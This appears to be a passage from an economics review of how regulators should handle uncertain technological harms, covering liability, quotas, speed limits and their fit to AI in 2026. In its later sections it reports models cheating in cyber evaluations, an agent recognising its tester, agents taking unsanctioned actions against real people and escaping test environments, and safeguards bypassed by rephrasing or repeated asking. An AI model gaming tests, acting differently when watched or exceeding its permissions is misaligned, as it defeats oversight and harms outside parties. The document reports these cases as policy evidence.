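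Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism*. The firm has learned enough to continue, but the same evidence would not persuade a regulator. The resulting loss can be unlimited if social damage grows faster than the scale of the project. Suppose a project of scale l gains l if it is safe. If it is harmful, the firm loses l and society loses l + l²/10. A firm that is 51% sure of safety expands as far as it can. Society's expected loss is about 5 at a scale of 10 and nearly 500 at a scale of 100. A tax of 0.1 per unit of scale only raises the confidence the firm needs to expand. A firm that is 56% sure still expands as far as it can, and society's expected loss at a scale of 100 is still more than 400.

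The regulator gets the best guarantee by charging a fixed fee to take part, with no further tax, and setting a hard quota on development. The firm must stop at the quota, however encouraging its evidence is, but until then it can respond freely to what it learns. If it stops early, the regulator would want to stop too, because the evidence must be bad enough to discourage even a firm less cautious than the regulator. The regulator sets the fee at the most the firm would pay if it expected to learn nothing. Learning can only make taking part more attractive, so the firm always pays.

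#### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo add the passage of time. The firm can learn by waiting as well as by doing, but it can't reverse what it has adopted. The regulator caps how far the technology can expand in each period, setting the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled adoption. The cap changes as public evidence arrives, and the firm pays nothing for staying below it.

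The speed limit never does worse than the regulator's own chosen path. No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than that path. A firm that goes slower than the limit must have had bad news or expect useful news later. Since the firm gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure, anything that makes slowing down worthwhile for the firm makes it at least as worthwhile for society.

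In the running example with irreversible adoption and a shared prior of 0.30, the limit on adoption is 59% in the first period, rising to 100% if no harm appears. Without the limit, a firm that bears half the damage would adopt everything at once, so the limit raises expected welfare from 0.19 to 0.28. If the firm also has a private test that catches half of all harmful technologies, it holds back the ones that fail, and welfare under the limit rises to 0.66. But the guarantee lowers welfare in this case, which would be 0.76 without any limit, because full adoption is the best choice after a clean result.

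Other rules can offer the same guarantee, but a regulator would later want to change them. Any such rule needs the same speed limit, and it may add payments, such as a bonus for expanding right up to the limit. Once the firm is partway there, the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus, since it encourages a firm with bad news to keep expanding. A speed limit without payments already matches what the regulator would choose at each date on the latest public evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to revise.

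Waiting may also give people time to make a harmful technology safe, through research or new laws. If so, the best rule is still a speed limit, but the regulator adjusts its own adoption path for the chance of a fix.

### The case for liability

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, comes closer to the opposite conclusion. Two versions of a technology, A and B, compete for scientists and users. Each has the same prior probability of being harmful, at most one half, and only use can reveal whether it is. Suppose each improvement adds 1 to a version's value and harm subtracts 1.5. A harmful version is then worth −0.5 after one improvement and 0.5 after two.

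This can make it worth improving a technology that is known to be harmful. If A has one improvement and has proved harmful, while B has none, another success would make A worth 0.5 or B worth 1 − 1.5μ. A is the better research target if μ is above one third. Economists had concluded from earlier models that governments should promote neglected alternatives to the leading technology. Gans's result weakens that case, because the alternative may turn out to be harmful too.

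Firms in this model ignore harm to others but don't underestimate it. A tax equal to the expected harm therefore leads to the best outcome, under one assumption about how research effort turns into success. Gans doubts that governments could tax a product before anyone had shown it to be harmful. If they can act only after harm is proven, he ranks liability at least as high as a tax, a tax at least as high as a ban on use, and a ban on use above a ban on research.

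A ban on research ranks last because firms go on using the harmful version and nobody can improve it. A ban on use prevents that damage but also keeps out an improved version that would be worth having. A tax on proven harm allows the improved version but leaves a rival, B, untaxed while its harm is unproven. Suppose the prior probability that B is harmful was one half, and half the economy has used it without incident. That probability is then one third, so after one improvement B is worth 0.5 to society but 1 to its users. Under full liability, the users would also value it at 0.5. If their liability were capped at the 1 they gain from B, they would value it at 0.67, which is still closer to its value to society than under the tax.

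The ranking depends on the size of the harm. If the harm in this example were greater than 2, two improvements could never make up for it, and Gans accepts that the case for bans would be stronger.

Gans and the supporters of caps disagree mainly about whether a firm expects to pay what the regulator expects society to lose. In Gans's model, the firm does expect to pay that amount, up to the limit of what it can pay, because everyone shares the same beliefs and the penalty is due when the harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues don't assume shared beliefs. Gans cites a 2023 version of their paper as finding that liability is optimal when it is unlimited, but in the May 2026 version this holds only if developers and society agree about the risk.

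Koh and Sanguanmoo keep the assumption of a shared prior but doubt that penalties will work, because harm may appear too late to influence a firm today and the firm may be unable to pay for it. Their 2024 paper replies to Gans that limited liability encouraged excessive risk-taking in finance before the 2008 crisis. They find that penalties linked to harm still help when they are capped, and that a quota can make up the shortfall. Gans himself calls liability a relatively optimistic assumption in practice.

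### If the regulator is wrong

A regulator that sets a cap acts on its own belief, while full liability lets the firm act on its belief. If the regulator's belief is 0.40 and the firm's is 0.20, the earlier table of losses from learning by doing shows that a cap of zero leads to a loss of 0.76 if the firm is right, and full liability leads to a loss of 0.38 if the regulator is right. Full liability therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the firm is right exceeds one third.

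Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and disagree little with them. They see the United States' reliance on the courts as suited to those conditions, and the EU's testing requirements as suited to serious disagreement. A regulator who isn't sure which case applies can set a cap of 59%, rather than 0% or 100%, and lose at most 0.12 in either case.

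A regulator can also be the more optimistic of the two. If the regulator's prior is 0.20 and the firm correctly believes 0.40, the cap is 100% and restrains nobody. A fully liable firm would still hold back, but the sheltered firm would adopt everything, at a loss to society of 0.38. Combining a cap with liability guards against optimism on either side, because adoption goes only as far as the more cautious of the two wants. But if the more cautious of them is mistaken, society loses the benefits of a safe technology.

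A pessimistic regulator's mistake lasts longer if its cap rules out any trial. Suppose adoption is reversible and the regulator puts the probability of harm at 0.60 when the correct figure is 0.20. Refusing the technology loses 1.12 and produces no evidence. Capping adoption at 5%, a trial large enough to expose nine in ten harmful technologies, loses only 0.42, because even this regulator approves the technology after a clean result.

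The regulator must also be able to judge the results. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper, the best quota changes only in response to what the regulator has learned, since a firm that wants to expand has little reason to report its doubts. A regulator who can't assess the evidence will therefore keep the quota where it is, even when the firm's confidence is justified.

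## How well do these models fit AI in 2026?

In the running example, a policymaker who puts the probability of harm at 0.40 should allow full use to learn about the harm if adoption is reversible, but refuse if it is irreversible. The choice also depends on whether tests can find the harm before anyone uses the technology. Several events in 2026, most of them in cybersecurity, bear on reversibility and testing.

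### Can AI adoption be undone?

Many AI models run on a company's own servers, so the company can switch them off. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, according to Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

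This looks like Gans's reversible case, but it was an easy test because customers had had only three days to build anything around Fable 5 and the order left older models in place. A model that a hospital had relied on for two years would be harder to withdraw. Withdrawal also can't undo what people have already done with a model.

The alarm that led to the order fits Gans's model less well. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave eight other models the same exploit task, including much weaker ones, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its finding is right, the alarm revealed no new danger.

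In Gans's model, a safe technology never raises an alarm, so a policymaker can permanently withdraw any technology that does. Suppose instead that harmful technologies raise an alarm half the time and safe ones one time in ten. If a policymaker initially puts the probability of harm at 30%, an alarm raises it to 68%. Withdrawal is still right, but about a third of the withdrawn technologies are safe, so the policymaker should keep investigating and be ready to bring them back. Anthropic used the June suspension in this way, training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

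#### Published weights

Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible". Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor or ban those users. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times.

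Publishing weights also rules out a partial trial, so at a prior of 0.40 it has a positive expected value only if the damage d is below 2.5. Even an optimist with a prior of 0.30 does much better by hosting the model first and publishing it only if no harm appears. This approach has an expected value of 0.73 if hosted use would reveal any harm, compared with 0.19 for publishing immediately. The real advantage is probably smaller, because people use the hosted model with its safeguards on but could turn them off in the published one.

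Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before they publish it. AISI found that removing risky material from protein models' training data was effective, but that users could undo some of the protection by training the models further.

Open models also limit what a government can achieve by withdrawing hosted ones. The institute tested GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, and found it matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The institute warns that this lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability two closed models made in April 2026.

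If an equally capable open model would arrive half a year later anyway, refusing the hosted one prevents only half a year of damage. It also forgoes only half a year of benefits, so the open model's arrival doesn't change the policymaker's choice if both models bring the same benefits and damage per month. How people use the half year can change the choice. If security teams get the hosted model first and repair the weaknesses they find with it, the later open model does less damage.

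Some users value open models because nobody can withdraw them. AISI lists this among their benefits, because a company that builds on an open model knows that its supplier can't change it or switch it off. Fable 5's customers didn't have that assurance. In the running example, at both 0.30 and 0.35, reversible adoption would be as good as the best irreversible trial even if people got about 28% less benefit from the technology because it might be withdrawn.

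#### Schools and jobs

The June order shows that governments can withdraw a particular model, but withdrawing AI from a school system or an industry is much harder. If a ministry blocks one chatbot in schools, for example, pupils and teachers can switch to another. The useful question is how many adopters would be stuck with AI, which Acemoglu and Lensman represent with the probability η.

In the running example, η can be the share of first-period adopters who cannot withdraw after bad news. The loss from being stuck is then multiplied by η, and the best level of first-period adoption is the earlier figure divided by η, up to 100%.

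| Share of adopters stuck (η) | Optimist at 0.30 | Pessimist at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 46% |
| 75% | 79% | 61% |
| 50% | 100% | 92% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

The optimist should hold back some adoption only if more than about 59% of adopters would be unable to stop using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed 50% for illustration, and at that level the optimist in this example holds nothing back and the pessimist adopts almost everywhere. So a moderate ability to reverse course is enough to justify wide use, if the damage stops when people stop using the technology. In schools the damage might persist, because pupils who learned less for several years would still be behind.

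### Can tests find the harm first?

Cybersecurity is the best current example of learning without wide use. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks, and measures how far a model can break into them by itself. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

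The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but its later models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took just over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

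Tests like these can influence a release before the public has used a model. While preparing Astra, OpenAI said the model's early results were strong enough that it could not rule out its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards more, which is the kind of learning by waiting that Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

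But a model that does well on the range could cause little damage in public use. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In the terms of Gans's model, the test can produce a false alarm.

In the running example with irreversible adoption, false alarms can change whether the optimist should wait for a test. Waiting for a test that catches half of all harmful technologies was worth 0.36 to the optimist at 0.30 and 0.27 to the pessimist at 0.35. If the test also wrongly flags one safe technology in five, these values fall to 0.23 and 0.15. The optimist would then do better to learn from use, which is worth 0.28. The pessimist should still wait, because learning from use is worth only 0.09.

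Measurements of capability can also be wrong. In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Limiting the computing a model can use can make it look less capable, and AISI found that raising the usual limit changes the results. In another experiment, an AI agent in a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it. A model that can do this could also behave differently during a test, which would make a test that finds no problems less reassuring.

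#### When the test itself does harm

In Gans's model, the only downside of lab learning is the time it takes. But during a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do.

The models took 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, and that they were not thought to have caused real-world harm. It compared the incident with cases at Anthropic and OpenAI in which agents escaped test environments and acted maliciously on the open internet.

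Testing a dangerous model can itself be a small, risky use of it. In the running example, the optimist should run the test without false alarms, rather than learn from use, only if its expected damage is below 0.08. For the pessimist, the limit is 0.18. Testers can reduce the damage by cutting off the model's internet access, but that makes the test less like real use. AISI announced changes to its security in October and said more work remained.

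Testers also learned from the incident what to test for. It included an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. By late September the institute was testing for such attacks in simulations, and it found that GPT-6 Astra made them more often than earlier OpenAI models. Harms first seen outside the laboratory can therefore guide later laboratory tests. Gans's model keeps the two kinds of learning separate, so it leaves out this benefit of early experience.

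None of this helps much with harms that depend on how society adjusts. A cyber range has a clear goal, and a model either reaches it or doesn't. There is no similar test for whether a generation of pupils learns to write or whether displaced workers find new jobs, so Gans's doubts about testing for such harms still apply.

### What did the limited release of Mythos reveal?

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their model, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic has since done so with Claude Mythos.

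This release differed from the trials in their model in who took part. By June, Anthropic was giving Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. These are the people least likely to misuse it, so seeing no harm among them is weak evidence about what would happen if criminals had it. If a trial had only a one in ten chance of exposing a harmful technology, seeing no harm would lower a prior of 35% to about 33%, barely enough to change the decision. With a nine in ten chance, it would lower the prior to 5%.

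The release had another purpose, which the models mostly leave out. Partners who use Mythos to find and repair flaws make later attacks less damaging, so the trial lowers d even if it reveals almost nothing about μ. This is a good reason to choose defenders as the first users, although a trial with defenders is less informative about misuse.

Anthropic also changed the product when it expanded access. In June it released the model to the public as Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, and kept the version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, for its partners. The policymaker in Gans's model chooses only the share of the economy that adopts. A company can also choose how much of a technology's ability to release, which changes both the benefit and the damage. For a policymaker at 0.30, safeguards that prevent damage of 1 are worth having in a single period if they reduce users' benefits by less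 than 0.30.

In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the harm seen in the short run equals the long-run harm plus a random error, so even a clear result from an early trial reduces uncertainty without removing it. A few months of testing with selected partners could show whether Mythos finds software flaws, but it probably wouldn't show what easy access to such a model would do to the security profession over ten years.

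### How far apart are people's beliefs?

Even leading researchers who have followed AI for decades disagree about its dangers. Among winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Karger and colleagues (2026), who document substantial disagreement among experts and the public about AI's economic effects.

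Turning such disagreement into values of μ is harder, because a question about economic effects concerns benefits as well as harms, and Gans treats the benefit b as known. Two people with different growth forecasts may agree completely about the danger. If they disagree about b, they also disagree about the threshold b/d that separates optimists from pessimists.

Questions about extinction have a different problem, since they cover only the worst outcome. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the experts' 10% to allow for lesser disasters, but this was a guess. An expert who thinks extinction almost impossible might still expect serious fraud or unemployment, and would look like an optimist in the survey.

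The policymaker also needs to know the probability of harm and the size of the damage separately. Suppose one expert puts a 7.5% probability on harm that does damage of 20, and another puts a 50% probability on damage of 3. Both expect damage of 1.5 per unit, so when b is 1 they both count as pessimists and expect to lose 0.5 in the first period. If adoption is reversible and full use reveals the harm, the first should adopt to learn, with an expected value of 0.33, while the second should refuse, because adopting is worth −0.05. The values differ because the first expert sees a much larger chance that the technology will turn out safe.

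That comparison holds only if the technology is withdrawn in time to limit the damage. If damage of 20 means a sudden catastrophe, the first expert's reason for adopting no longer applies. A survey would need questions about warning signs and recovery as well as probabilities.

It is also unclear what respondents assume about policy. In the models, μ describes the technology before the policymaker decides anything. Someone who expects governments to regulate AI well may give a low probability of disaster even if they think unregulated AI is very dangerous. Using that answer as μ would count the benefits of regulation before anyone had introduced it, and could lead the policymaker to conclude that regulation isn't needed.

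Insurers' decisions offer a different kind of evidence, since insurers lose money if their estimates are wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. The insurers may find the risk too ambiguous to price, so this doesn't show that they think harm is likely. Either way, these exclusions weaken the case for relying on liability, because a developer without insurance may be unable to pay for the damage it causes.

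### Pause, or release and learn?

The 2023 pause letter said that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and that larger possible effects should require more confidence. This standard puts the burden of proof on developers and assumes that the necessary evidence can arrive before they build the next system.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion in a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues. He expected potentially serious problems in cybersecurity and biology, and thought the longer-term risks were hard to imagine precisely. But he thought the only appropriate way to deal with them was "to ship product and learn". His argument therefore depends on harm showing up through use and on companies being able to correct it afterwards, rather than on a low μ.

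The two sides were partly talking about different things. The pause proposed in the letter would have stopped only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. People could have kept using GPT-4, and schools and offices would have kept producing evidence about the models already in use. The claim that nobody learns from use during a pause is therefore right for the next model, which nobody has yet, but not for AI as a whole.

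The loss from a short pause can also be small compared with the possible loss from a permanent commitment. Suppose a technology would be in use for ten years, adoption is irreversible, and the policymaker doesn't discount. For an optimist at 0.30 in the running example, a six-month pause is worthwhile if tests during the pause would catch at least 1% of harmful technologies. For a more confident optimist at 0.10, the tests would have to catch about 18%. If adoption is reversible, neither should pause, because they can use the technology during testing and withdraw it if the results are bad.

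In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that, with hindsight, the call for a pause seems "premature" because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. They add that society may still be some distance from needing any policy action. They recommend speed limits as a method but do not claim that the limits should be tight today.

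The learning these models describe did happen, as the cyber tests show. But a good outcome doesn't prove the earlier decision was right. The merits of the 2023 proposal depend on what people could reasonably have believed then and what six months of research would have found.

Their judgement also came before AISI's incident report and the December cyber results. Neither directly contradicts it, since AISI doesn't think its incident caused real-world harm. However, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest network and the next generation always did, so three quiet years with weaker models are limited evidence that more capable ones will be safe.

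Some people want slower progress for reasons that don't depend on learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Pope Leo XIV, who asks in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". They also quote Samuel Butler, who in 1872 feared how fast machines were changing and wanted to destroy the more advanced ones. Butler was confident that machines would come to dominate people, so he would have seen no point in a trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo reject that position because, they say, we do not know.

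A more moderate argument for delay is that it gives people time to make a technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that this is harder once the technology is widely used. If so, even a policymaker who expected to learn nothing might delay adoption while researchers worked on a solution. The limited release of Mythos suggests that using a technology can also help people make it safe, since defenders needed Mythos to make it less dangerous.

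### How do US and EU policies compare with the models?

In May 2026, Guerreiro and colleagues described the United States as relying on the courts, but within weeks this was out of date for the most advanced models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and ten days later the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two models.

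OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that companies can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

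GPT-5.6's limited stage resembles the capped trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend before approval, but it lasted only 12 days. That may be long enough for experts to probe the model's safeguards, but it would reveal almost nothing about jobs or schools. A trial is useful only if harm shows up before the next decision. In the running example, a pessimist at 0.35 stopped running irreversible trials once delays more than halved the chance of seeing harm in time.

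The rules for future trials are also secret. The White House finalised its framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covers. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the limit changes with public evidence, so a firm can predict how good or bad news will change the limit. Without published rules, a firm can't predict this, and no one can check whether the regulator is following the evidence.

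All the models assume a policymaker who wants to maximise social welfare, so none of the guarantees that economists have proved for speed limits apply to a cap chosen for political reasons. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. It fears that a president could use control over releases to reward allies and punish critics. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

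The framework's most surprising feature, if the reporting is right, is an exemption for open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three unnamed people. The models in this literature support treating open-weight AI more strictly, because a mistake with published weights is the hardest to correct. At a prior of 0.40, the policymaker in the running example should allow a hosted model but not the publication of its weights.

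This could be defended if open models are less capable and so do less damage. If d were 2 for an open model and 3 for a hosted one, the policymaker at 0.40 could allow both. But open models were only four to seven months behind in AISI's tests, and the framework reportedly defines the models it covers by comparison with the most advanced ones at the time. An open model could therefore match the hacking ability of a model that officials had examined half a year earlier and still not be examined. That would be reasonable only if defences against hacking had improved enough in the meantime.

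The EU's approach is closer to setting limits in advance. Its AI Act sorts uses by risk, provides for sandboxes and bans some uses outright. Guerreiro and colleagues see this approach as similar to what they recommend, and the bans resemble the one Acemoglu and Lensman favour for the most dangerous sectors.

The Act's bans only loosely resemble the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because they have no expiry date, while the model's ban ends once enough time has passed without harm. A permanent ban makes sense for a use that would be unacceptable even if it worked as intended. But if a use is banned because its effects are uncertain, a permanent ban could keep policymakers from learning what those effects are, unless tests or experience elsewhere can provide the evidence.

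The other difference is that EU sandboxes are voluntary for companies, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues make a trial compulsory whenever the regulator expects too much harm from full release. In their model, the most optimistic developers most need a limit. Those developers also have the least reason to volunteer for a small supervised test, because they already believe their product is safe.
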